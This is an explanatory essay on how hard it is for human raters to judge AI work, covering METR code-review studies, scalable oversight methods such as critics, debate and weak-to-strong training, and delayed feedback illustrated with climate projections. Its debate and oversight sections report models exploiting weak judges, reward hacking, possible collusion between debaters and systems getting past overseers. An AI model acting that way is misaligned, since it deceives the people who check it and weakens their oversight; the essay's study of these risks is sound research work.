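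Ordinary peer review is much less thorough. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021, the conference had two committees review the same papers independently, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Ratings that inconsistent would be a noisy training signal even without AI-written submissions.

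### Code that passes its tests

Software developers can avoid some of the checking by running tests. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with a full human review of the same code.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts in full and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair one of these four, about a third of the time the original programmers had taken for a whole task.

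Four attempts are too few to support a general conclusion, and METR's staff didn't maintain the projects they were judging. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) improves on both points. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models, without being told which changes came from AI. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were only untidy, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem.

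The maintainers were also inconsistent, or at least stricter than their predecessors. METR slipped in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to correct for this, but the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. METR doesn't treat this gap as a fixed limit on the models' abilities, because they had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after getting comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better.

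METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, depends heavily on who or what judges the work. It is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs. On these coding problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR warns that both estimates are rough because the benchmark contains few very short or very long tasks.

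METR's main series of time horizons uses a different set of tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises these tasks as unrealistic and points out that they also rely on automatic scoring. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That figure can't be divided by six to estimate what a human reviewer would accept, because the tasks and the model are both different. It covers work that a program can score and doesn't measure how much of a 16-hour project a person could check.

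It is hard even to measure how long people take on long tasks. Most of the tasks used for the original horizons took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). An updated set from January 2026 had 31 tasks of 8 hours or longer, but METR had timed people on only five of them. Timing one person on a 16-hour task takes at least two working days, and that person's time is a poor guide to how long others would need.

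### A company that doubled its output

The fullest record of overload at work is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double engineers' output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes). The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

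The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Not all of the increase was due to AI. The researchers compared each developer with colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate is a gain of 46%.

Across the company, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to check. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than doubled.

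The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The company also handled more pull requests than before, so a rough estimate of how the amount of human review changed has to combine the human shares with the growth in volume.

| | Before | April 2026 |
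|---|---|---|
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests with human comments rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. So each reviewer seems to have done about as much careful reviewing as before, and nearly all the extra work went through with a silent approval or no human review. He and colleagues found the same pattern in individual records, where the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout while silent approvals roughly doubled.

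Reviewers still scrutinized AI's code, though. Pull requests labelled as AI-written got about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. Human attention declined across the company's code in general, most of which AI was now writing.

#### What flat merge and revert rates can show

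None of this visibly harmed the company's usual measures of quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow merged AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature.

This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If lighter review had let through a lot of code that obviously didn't work, developers would have had to undo or repair much more of it. The automated reviewers may also have caught faults that people used to catch.

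The merge rate is the weaker measure, because it can stay high while the code gets worse if reviewers approve more code without reading it. Reverts are better evidence, but somebody has to notice a fault before reverting the code, and a security hole or a confusing design may go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and how easy the code will be to maintain. They studied only one company, which was keen on AI and didn't limit spending on AI tools, so other companies may get different results.

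Training a model on the same records, with every merged pull request counted as a human approval, would reward code that gets past busy reviewers. The records don't show whether a reviewer who approved without comment spent an hour on the code or never opened it. To find out how reliable such approvals are, the company could have maintainers review a random sample of merged code in full, as METR did with its benchmark code.

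## Can raters be helped to judge work they cannot judge alone?

Given enough time, the software company's reviewers could have checked any single pull request properly, but even a mathematician with plenty of time may not be able to judge the results in some of OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided. Developers can split the work into pieces small enough to judge, have a model point out flaws in the work, or have two models argue about it in front of a rater. They can also train a system on flawed judgements and hope that it learns something better than those judgements.

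### Testing help when nobody knows the answer

Testing whether help makes raters more accurate requires knowing the right answers. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this is difficult because people, by definition, struggle to evaluate the tasks that call for scalable oversight.

Researchers test ways of helping raters through an approach called sandwiching, which *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) describes as placing the model between laypeople and experts in ability. The laypeople judge with the help being tested but can't consult the experts. Researchers then use the experts' answers to check how often the laypeople were right.

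*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested a simple form of help by having participants answer difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they did unaided, so people can get useful help from a source they can't fully trust. But this kind of test, called sandwiching, only works where experts know the answers. Developers who use a method on questions experts can't answer have to assume that it still works.

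### Splitting the task

To judge a summary of a 100,000-word novel, a rater has to read the novel, which takes nearly seven hours at 250 words a minute. Suppose a model splits the book into pieces of 2,500 words and summarises each in 250 words. It then summarises the summaries in the same way until only one summary is left.

| Text to summarise | Length | Summaries to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The novel | 100,000 words | 40 |
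| Summaries of the passages | 10,000 words | 4 |
| Summaries of those summaries | 1,000 words | 1 |

Each judgement now takes at most about ten minutes of reading. But a rater who made all 45 judgements would read 111,000 words, more than the book itself contains. The method saves time only because raters can judge a sample of the pieces and the model can apply what it learns to the rest.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarize passages of a book and then combine those summaries into a summary of the whole. They split the books by a fixed rule and trained the model with both imitation and RLHF, as OpenAI later did for InstructGPT. Raters judged each summary only against the text it directly summarized. The researchers estimate that labels for whole books would have cost over 50 times as much each. Training on just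 the opening of each book, about a dozen passages and the summary that combined them, worked about as well as training on all levels.

They tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020, which it hadn't seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Slightly over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5, as human summaries sometimes did. On average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events.

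Part of the problem is that errors accumulate. If each of the 45 judgements is right 97% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 45 are right is 0.97⁴⁵, or about 25%. Wu and colleagues did find that whole-book summaries scored well below the summaries from any single step.

The 25% figure is realistic for a long proof, where one bad step can invalidate everything after it, but too pessimistic for a novel. Most details in a passage summary are left out of the final summary, so a mistake about a minor character usually drops out. A rater at a higher level may also notice that two summaries contradict each other. And if mistakes cluster in a few confusing books, more of the other books will have none.

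Other faults don't belong to any one piece, and more reliable raters wouldn't catch them. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The wider chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also mention resentment that builds through many small details, each too minor to be included in a chapter summary. A contradiction between page 3 and page 90 of a contract would be lost in the same way if either clause seemed unimportant by itself.

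### AI critics

A critic is a model that reads an answer and writes down what is wrong with it. The rater still judges the answer. A critic helps if confirming a fault is easier than finding it, as is usually the case with a bug in a program.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to criticise summaries by imitating criticisms that people had written. They asked raters to find as many flaws as they could, either alone or with eight of the model's criticisms to help them. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that a person had deliberately made hard to spot. Raters found this flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help.

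The people who had planted the flaws judged every criticism the raters submitted, to check whether raters had simply accepted whatever the critic suggested. They considered 71% of the criticisms valid when raters had help and 73% when raters had none, so the extra criticisms were about as good as the others. Raters with help also gave lower scores to summaries that a model had written, an average of 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6 without help.

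Less encouragingly, the models could often detect that an answer was flawed without being able to describe the flaw, which doesn't help a rater find it. The researchers found no clear sign that the gap between detecting and describing flaws was closing in larger models.

#### Bugs and false alarms

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the method to computer code by training CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and described each one, so that the researchers knew what a critic should find. The other steps followed the usual RLHF procedure, except that raters compared criticisms instead of answers.

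CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code, even though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second raters working without a critic rated about 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. In about three quarters of those answers, the reported problem didn't change the rating much.

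AI critics invent bugs and complain about trivia much more often than people do. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs contain a serious bug, and a critic flags 80 of those and 180 of the other 900. A rater who believes every flag will wrongly mark down 180 programs. A rater who can tell correct flags from false ones 90% of the time will accept 72 of the correct flags and only 18 of the false ones. So the benefit depends heavily on how well raters can check a flag, which is a smaller version of the problem of judging the whole program.

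In the experiment, contractors who worked with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues didn't train a new model on the improved ratings because that would have been expensive, and they concede that critics could introduce consistent biases into the data. The experiment also used only short, single-file programs. An agent's changes to a large project are harder to criticise because a fault may be spread over many files.

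### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. The judge picks a winner, and in training the winner gets the reward. Each debater therefore gains by exposing the other's false claims. The method relies on the assumption that a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

A debate can also greatly reduce how much the judge has to read. Suppose two debaters disagree about the final summary of the 100,000-word novel. One of them can name the second-level summary that contains the mistake, then the passage summary it came from, then the sentence in the novel. The judge makes 3 judgements instead of 45. If each is 97% reliable, all three are right about 91% of the time. Likewise, checking the whole 100-section report for contradictions takes about 91 hours, but if a debater points one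 out, a rater can confirm it in 11 minutes by reading and comparing the two sections.

The 2018 paper gives a theoretical version of this argument. In an idealised setting, a judge who can only make quick checks can use a debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger than the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which is unrealistic. They designed protocols in which a manageable number is enough, even against a dishonest debater with far more computing power. The theory still assumes that the judge follows the argument correctly. The 2018 paper's only experiment was a basic one with images of handwritten digits.

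#### When the judge can't see the evidence

The best result for debate comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read. Two copies of a model, which had the full text, argued for different answers over three rounds. They could quote the story, and a tool marked each quotation that appeared in it. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and for the wrong one otherwise.

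| Judge | No help | Lone adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also used best-of-*n* to make the models more persuasive, with another model picking the most convincing argument. AI judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, because the honest side gained more than the dishonest one, but less accurate when a lone adviser was more persuasive.

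But these debaters' advantage over the judge was access to the text, not better reasoning. Verified quotations gave the judge firm evidence, and a subtle mathematical argument may offer no equivalent. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested debate on mathematics, code, logic and images, with weaker models in place of human judges. Debate beat the lone adviser on every task, but where the debaters had no hidden text, it didn't consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone.

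The lone adviser is also a weak baseline for debate, because it has to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) compared two kinds of help with a stronger baseline, in which people consulted a leading model that gave its own view. Neither did better than that baseline, and according to the paper, no such method was known to have done so in a public test with human judges and a modern model. A rater who always agrees with a model that is right 95% of the time will be right just as often, which is better than Khan's judges managed. But always agreeing offers no protection against a model that misleads on purpose, which is what debate is meant to provide.

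#### Recent studies with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without hiding any text. People chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of them started with a false belief about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who questioned a single adviser instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

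The gain from debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing. Judging by the percentages, there were also only 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the other, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be chance. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that AI judges with human personas reached 78.5% accuracy after debates about COVID-19, compared with 70.1% for people.

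An honest debater may also lose to an opponent who uses rhetorical tricks. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of them, one side used a trick: jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy, or repeated use of information introduced early. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only tricks that swayed at least one AI judge, so the average trick may have a smaller effect.

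Judges in the same study were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap may partly reflect differences in difficulty between the mysteries, as well as speaking order, because the experiment used only four stories and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two.

According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the first evidence that debate training leads to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. They also cite an experiment in which debaters got better at mathematics but learned to exploit a weaker AI judge. Neither result involves human judges, so it is still unclear how reliable people's verdicts would remain after thousands of rounds of training against them.

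### Training on imperfect labels

Developers could also leave the raters' mistakes uncorrected and rely on the trained system not to repeat them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023) studied this by training strong models on labels from weaker ones. The weak model represents human raters, and the strong model represents a future system more capable than they are. The researchers held back the correct answers until the end, when they used them to test whether the strong model had outperformed the weak one.

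A student model can outperform the weak teacher that labels its training data if, as in Mallen and Belrose's tests, the labels only have to bring out knowledge the student already has. If the teacher is right 70% of the time, the student trained on its labels is right 80% of the time, and the same student trained on perfect labels is right 90% of the time, then the student trained on the teacher's labels has made up half of the difference between 70% and 90%.

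*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a mathematical account. Under certain assumptions, the student improves on its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between them

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. If the student copies its teacher exactly, the disagreement is zero and the formula does not guarantee any improvement. The paper recommends against training the strong model for too long, because it starts to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. It also finds that the teacher's quality remains one of the main limits.

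The method is most promising when the mistakes look like random noise. If raters regularly accept wrong answers that sound confident, the rule "say what raters will accept" fits their labels better than "say what is true", and a strong model can readily learn the first rule. Small models may also make different mistakes from people, so a strong model that avoids copying a small model's errors may still copy human ones. The training also gives raters no new information, so it doesn't help them notice if the system has learned the wrong rule.

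### When the helper misleads

The main objection to critics and debaters is that a model able to correct a rater's beliefs can also mislead the rater. A critic could point out a harmless flaw and omit a serious one. If the critic and the system come from the same model, they may miss the same flaws and have the same aims.

People seem to be at a disadvantage when they compete with AI to persuade others. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more reliably persuasive than professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament. The experts lost even when they picked the issue, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000. They matched the AI only after training with a coaching tool, and only when the AI had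 to write at human speed and length. The AI's advantage apparently came from producing more information more quickly.

These experiments measured persuasion, not whether people ended up with true beliefs, and the persuader faced no equally skilled opponent. Debate adds such an opponent, and in Khan's experiment, judges were more likely to reach the correct answer when both sides were more persuasive. Liu's results suggest that an opponent can't counter every persuasive trick, but the opponent in that study couldn't adapt, because the researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's replies unchanged.

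Hackenburg's results also support limiting how much a helper may write. Khan and colleagues capped the whole exchange at 900 words, and Carro and colleagues allowed each debater 100 words per turn. A cap stops a debater from overwhelming the judge with claims, but it restricts an honest debater who needs space to explain something complicated.

A more promising approach is to have the AI helper show raters evidence without its verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied raters who checked facts in answers from Google's Gemini. An AI checker was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while a majority vote of human raters was right about 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the checker only 60.5%. The researchers gave these sentences to raters and varied which parts of the checker's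 work the raters could see.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the checker was right | Accuracy when the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the checker | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Its reasoning and verdict as well | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Raters who saw an automated checker's verdict and reasoning followed the verdict too readily. Raters who saw only search results and quotations became more accurate when the checker was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. When raters judged the hard sentences with this kind of help and the checker's verdicts were used for the rest, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, higher than either people or the checker achieved alone. Showing raters two opposing write-ups, a one-round debate, neither helped nor harmed them.

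After the same pool of raters had practised, quotations no longer made them more accurate, and seeing the checker's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate. Developers would therefore have to keep testing whether their raters still benefit from such help.

Hiding an AI's answers from raters can also make them less accurate. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17 points when the AI was right, but did not raise it significantly when the AI was wrong. Others answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the AI's answers. They were less at risk of relying on the AI too much, but when it was right they scored 25 points lower than those who had seen its answers, which was also below the score of people with no help.

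Developers can also combine several judges. In Carro's experiment, votes weighted by each judge's confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, while letting the judges discuss the case did not improve accuracy further. Voting helps less when the same trick fools most judges. In that case, planted errors like those in the CriticGPT experiment are more useful because they show how often raters miss them, though only for the kinds of error that somebody has thought to plant.

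### As the gap grows

CriticGPT and the debaters in these experiments were at most moderately more capable than the people they helped. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels and colleagues, tries to predict what happens when the overseen system pulls further ahead. The researchers had stronger and weaker models play against each other in four games: a debate, the deception game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a war game. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. In the basic Elo formula, the weaker side's chance of winning is

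1 / (1 + 10^(rating gap / 400))

This gives 50% for equal players, 24% for a gap of 200 points and 9% for a gap of 400. The games didn't all follow general ability this closely. In the debate game, a more capable judge did better, but the side trying to deceive the judge did no better as its general ability rose, presumably because its opponent could answer it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, for a given gap, debate had the highest success rate of the four methods, but every method became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger.

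The players in these games were AIs, and a person's rating in them is unknown. The debate result also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other. Two copies of one model might both do better by not challenging certain falsehoods, and a judge who relies on them to find faults would be unlikely to notice.

People don't become more capable each time a new model comes out, so if they oversee every system directly, the gap between them and the systems can only widen. Engels and colleagues therefore study nested oversight, in which people check a slightly stronger system, which then helps to check the next one, and so on. If each of five steps works 90% of the time, the whole chain works 59% of the time. This assumes that every step has to work, which is closer to the truth here than it was for the novel, because a system that gets past its overseer at one step becomes the overseer at the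 next.

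## Why is it hard to train on results that arrive years later?

Critics, debaters and quotations can only help a rater with facts that somebody can find out today. Some answers depend on events that haven't happened yet, as in climate forecasting. The WMO, the United Nations' weather agency, calculates its standard climate averages over 30-year periods, such as 1991 to 2020. Suppose an AI system predicts the average temperature in Madrid for 2041 to 2070. A rater can read the prediction in seconds, but nobody can score it until 2070 is over.

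A rater today can judge only whether the prediction looks plausible, for instance because it agrees with published projections. Developers therefore have the human rating *H* more than 40 years before anybody knows the intended value *V*. Training on *H* rewards predictions that people in the 2020s find convincing. Developers could avoid this by waiting for the result, but they would get few rounds of correction and few independent cases, and they would be unsure which decision caused the result. The world and the system would also have changed by then.

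### Few rounds and few cases

Training on human feedback requires fresh ratings as the policy changes. Without them, an agent playing Pong learned to prolong rallies instead of scoring. If each result takes ten years, developers can correct the system only three times in 30 years. Faster computers don't help much, because a system that makes a million predictions for 2041 to 2070 in an afternoon will get all the scores at once and can't use one score to improve the next prediction.

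Even ten years may be too short to judge a prediction. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared old projections of global warming with the temperatures that followed. They left a projection from 2007 out of their main analysis because the uncertainties over 2007 to 2017 were too large for them to draw many useful conclusions.

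A small number of results also makes it hard to tell skill from luck. Suppose one forecaster gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right and another tosses a coin.

| Independent results | Chance that the coin-tosser does at least as well |
|---|---|
| 3 | 46% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 30 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.2% |

The problem is worse when developers choose among many candidates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate systems are right 70% of the time and the other 900 guess, so they are right half the time. After three results, about 34 of the good systems and 112 of the guessers have perfect records, so about three quarters of the perfect records belong to guessers. After ten results, only about three good systems and one guesser still have perfect records.

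These calculations assume independent results, which are scarcer than predictions. A system that underestimates global warming will probably predict temperatures that are too low in most cities, so forecasts for a thousand cities don't provide a thousand independent results. Waiting for the next standard 30-year average doesn't add much either, since 2041–2070 and 2051–2080 share 20 years.

### Which decision caused the result?

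When a bad result arrives, developers have to work out what to change. In 1988, James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published three projections of global warming. Scenario B, which they considered perhaps the most plausible, overestimated the warming up to 2017 by about 54%. The projection combined a climate model with assumptions about future emissions, and either could have been wrong.

Hausfather and colleagues separated the two by looking at how much the model warmed for a given forcing. Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other influences cause, measured in watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 of these units, so

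implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × temperature change / forcing change

If the temperature rises by 0.5°C while the forcing rises by 1 unit, the implied warming is 1.85°C per doubling. Researchers can calculate this figure for a projection and for the real world, then compare the two even if actual emissions differed from those the projection assumed.

In Scenario B, forcing grew 27% faster than it really did, mostly because Hansen's team expected too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so by this rough calculation the model's response to forcing was only about 21% too strong, which is within the uncertainty of the observations. A developer who knew only about the 54% error would have weakened the model's response far too much.

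Good results can also mislead, because they can come from errors that offset each other. Several climate models from the 1970s left out the time it takes to warm the oceans, which probably made them respond too strongly to forcing. They also included only carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. The two errors roughly cancelled, so the projected temperatures were about right. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change. A 1970 projection by Mitchell scored 0.91 on temperature but only 0.41 on its response to forcing. Training on the temperature score would have reinforced both errors.

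Climate scientists could tell these errors apart because they had separate estimates of the forcing. Someone judging how an AI system ran a company for ten years may have only the final profit and a record of many thousands of decisions. The reward model in the 2017 experiments also had to assign credit to individual steps, but it was trained on thousands of comparisons.

### The system has moved on

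By the time anyone could test the old climate models, newer ones had replaced them. Hausfather and colleagues call virtually all of the models they examined "operationally obsolete". A language model from 2026 will presumably be obsolete long before 2071, when its prediction for Madrid can be scored.

The score would still have some use, because developers could add the question and the correct answer to a later model's training data. But the later model would make its own mistakes, which the earlier model's score wouldn't reveal. The world will also have changed, and a method that worked while emissions were rising may work less well once they fall. Even an accurate assessment of the old method may therefore be a poor guide to the next 30 years.

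### Advice that looked sound before 2008

A delay of a few years is enough to cause trouble. Suppose a bank in 2005 had trained an AI adviser on its own bankers' approval. The adviser could recommend buying securities backed by American mortgages or betting that they would fail. Most bankers would have approved the first recommendation, because the securities paid good interest and seemed safe, and thought the second eccentric. In the financial crisis, many of the securities lost much of their value, and the few investors who had bet against them made fortunes.

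The raters already believed the wrong thing, so the adviser wouldn't have had to deceive anybody, and a larger panel of bankers would mostly have repeated the mistake. Waiting a year before rating the advice would have made things worse, because securities bought in 2004 were generally still paying out in 2005, which would have seemed to confirm the advice. The thousands of mortgages behind a security all depended on the same housing market, so they weren't the thousands of separate cases they appeared to be.

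An expert with unlimited time might have seen the danger, as a few investors did. But a developer in 2005 would have had to know which experts to believe before the evidence showed who was right.

### Scoring against the past

Developers can avoid the wait by using questions whose answers are already known. Climate scientists call this hindcasting. They start a model in, say, 1850, give it the recorded changes in greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and other influences, and compare the temperatures it simulates with the historical record. If the model does badly, they can change it and try again straight away, so they can run many rounds without waiting years for each result.

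A hindcast is a weaker test than a real forecast because the modellers already know the answer. Hausfather and colleagues therefore looked only at what models had projected for the years after their publication. Their main analysis covered 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, four projected too much and three too little. After the researchers allowed for errors in the assumed forcing, 14 were consistent. *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, a figure from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, shows a selection of these projections with temperatures up to 2020.

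This record is impressive, particularly for the 1970s models, because people at the time thought the world had been cooling for decades. It is good evidence that the physics behind the models was broadly right. But all 17 projections are of the same quantity on one planet over overlapping periods, so they amount to far fewer than 17 independent tests.

The record also shows that early approval can reveal little about how well a projection will turn out. The editors of *Science* accepted both Rasool and Schneider's projection, published in 1971, and Broecker's, published in 1975. Broecker's later scored 0.85 for skill on temperature, and Rasool and Schneider's scored 0.19.

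#### When modellers tune to the record

A model can match the past because its makers adjusted it to do so. *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) gives an unusually open account of one case. After the team fixed some programming errors, the model's climate sensitivity (its eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) rose to about 7°C, twice that of the previous version. That version had already warmed more than the real world did in the twentieth century.

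The team decided to lower the model's sensitivity to about 3°C. They ran the model overnight with the sea surface 4°C warmer, estimated the sensitivity from the result, changed how the model handled clouds, and tried again. The most effective change was making shallow clouds mix more with the surrounding air. The final model had a sensitivity of about 2.8°C and matched the past century's warming very well.

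The match can't count as independent evidence for the model, because the team was aiming for it. The model isn't necessarily wrong, and the changes to its clouds had some physical justification. In a survey of 23 modelling centres that Mauritsen and Roeckner cite, 35% called twentieth-century warming an important target during development, while 30% didn't consider it at all. Anyone comparing the centres' hindcasts would need to know which centres had aimed to match that warming.

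Tuning is risky because different models can fit the same past. Greenhouse gases warm the planet, while aerosols, tiny particles from pollution, cool it by an uncertain amount. A model that responds too strongly to forcing can still match the record if its aerosol cooling is also too strong. The table shows two invented models of this kind. Warming is the response multiplied by the net forcing (greenhouse forcing minus aerosol cooling).

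| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Response per unit of forcing | 0.5°C | 1.0°C |
| Past: greenhouse forcing minus aerosol cooling | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Past warming | 1.0°C | 1.0°C |
| Future: greenhouse forcing minus aerosol cooling | 6 − 1 = 5 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Future warming | 2.5°C | 4.0°C |

The two models' projections of the future differ by 1.5°C even though their results for the past match, because greenhouse gases keep increasing while aerosols don't. Checking the record in more detail can help. Mauritsen and Roeckner found that combining a high sensitivity with strong aerosol cooling would have made their model too cold in the second half of the twentieth century. They still regard a reasonable match with the past as a "necessary, but insufficient" test.

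Hindcasting is also difficult with a language model because it may have been trained on text about what happened next. A model trained on text from 2026 will advise a banker in 2005 against mortgage securities even if it has no skill at forecasting. For a fair test, developers would need to use a model whose training data ended before the crisis, or ask about events after the model's training data ended and again wait for the results.

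### When the future leaves the recorded range

Machine-learned climate models make this problem easier to study, because they learn from records instead of starting from physical equations. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) compares several of them under the same rules. The models learned from a reconstruction of the world's weather between 1979 and 2014, and the researchers tested them on the years that followed, up to 2024. Each model received the actual sea surface temperatures and predicted how the atmosphere would behave.

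The AI models reproduced past climate patterns more faithfully than a conventional climate model, and they simulated the effects of El Niño well. They varied widely in how well they reproduced the warming trend, even for the years they had trained on. When the researchers raised sea surface temperatures well above the recorded range, the models' predictions differed greatly. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), a review, concludes from these results that reproducing the historical climate well isn't enough to make a climate model credible.

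According to *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026), the models it compares don't take carbon dioxide as an input because of concerns about overfitting. Carbon dioxide rose steadily throughout the training period, so a model could presumably have used it to infer the date instead of learning how it affects the climate.

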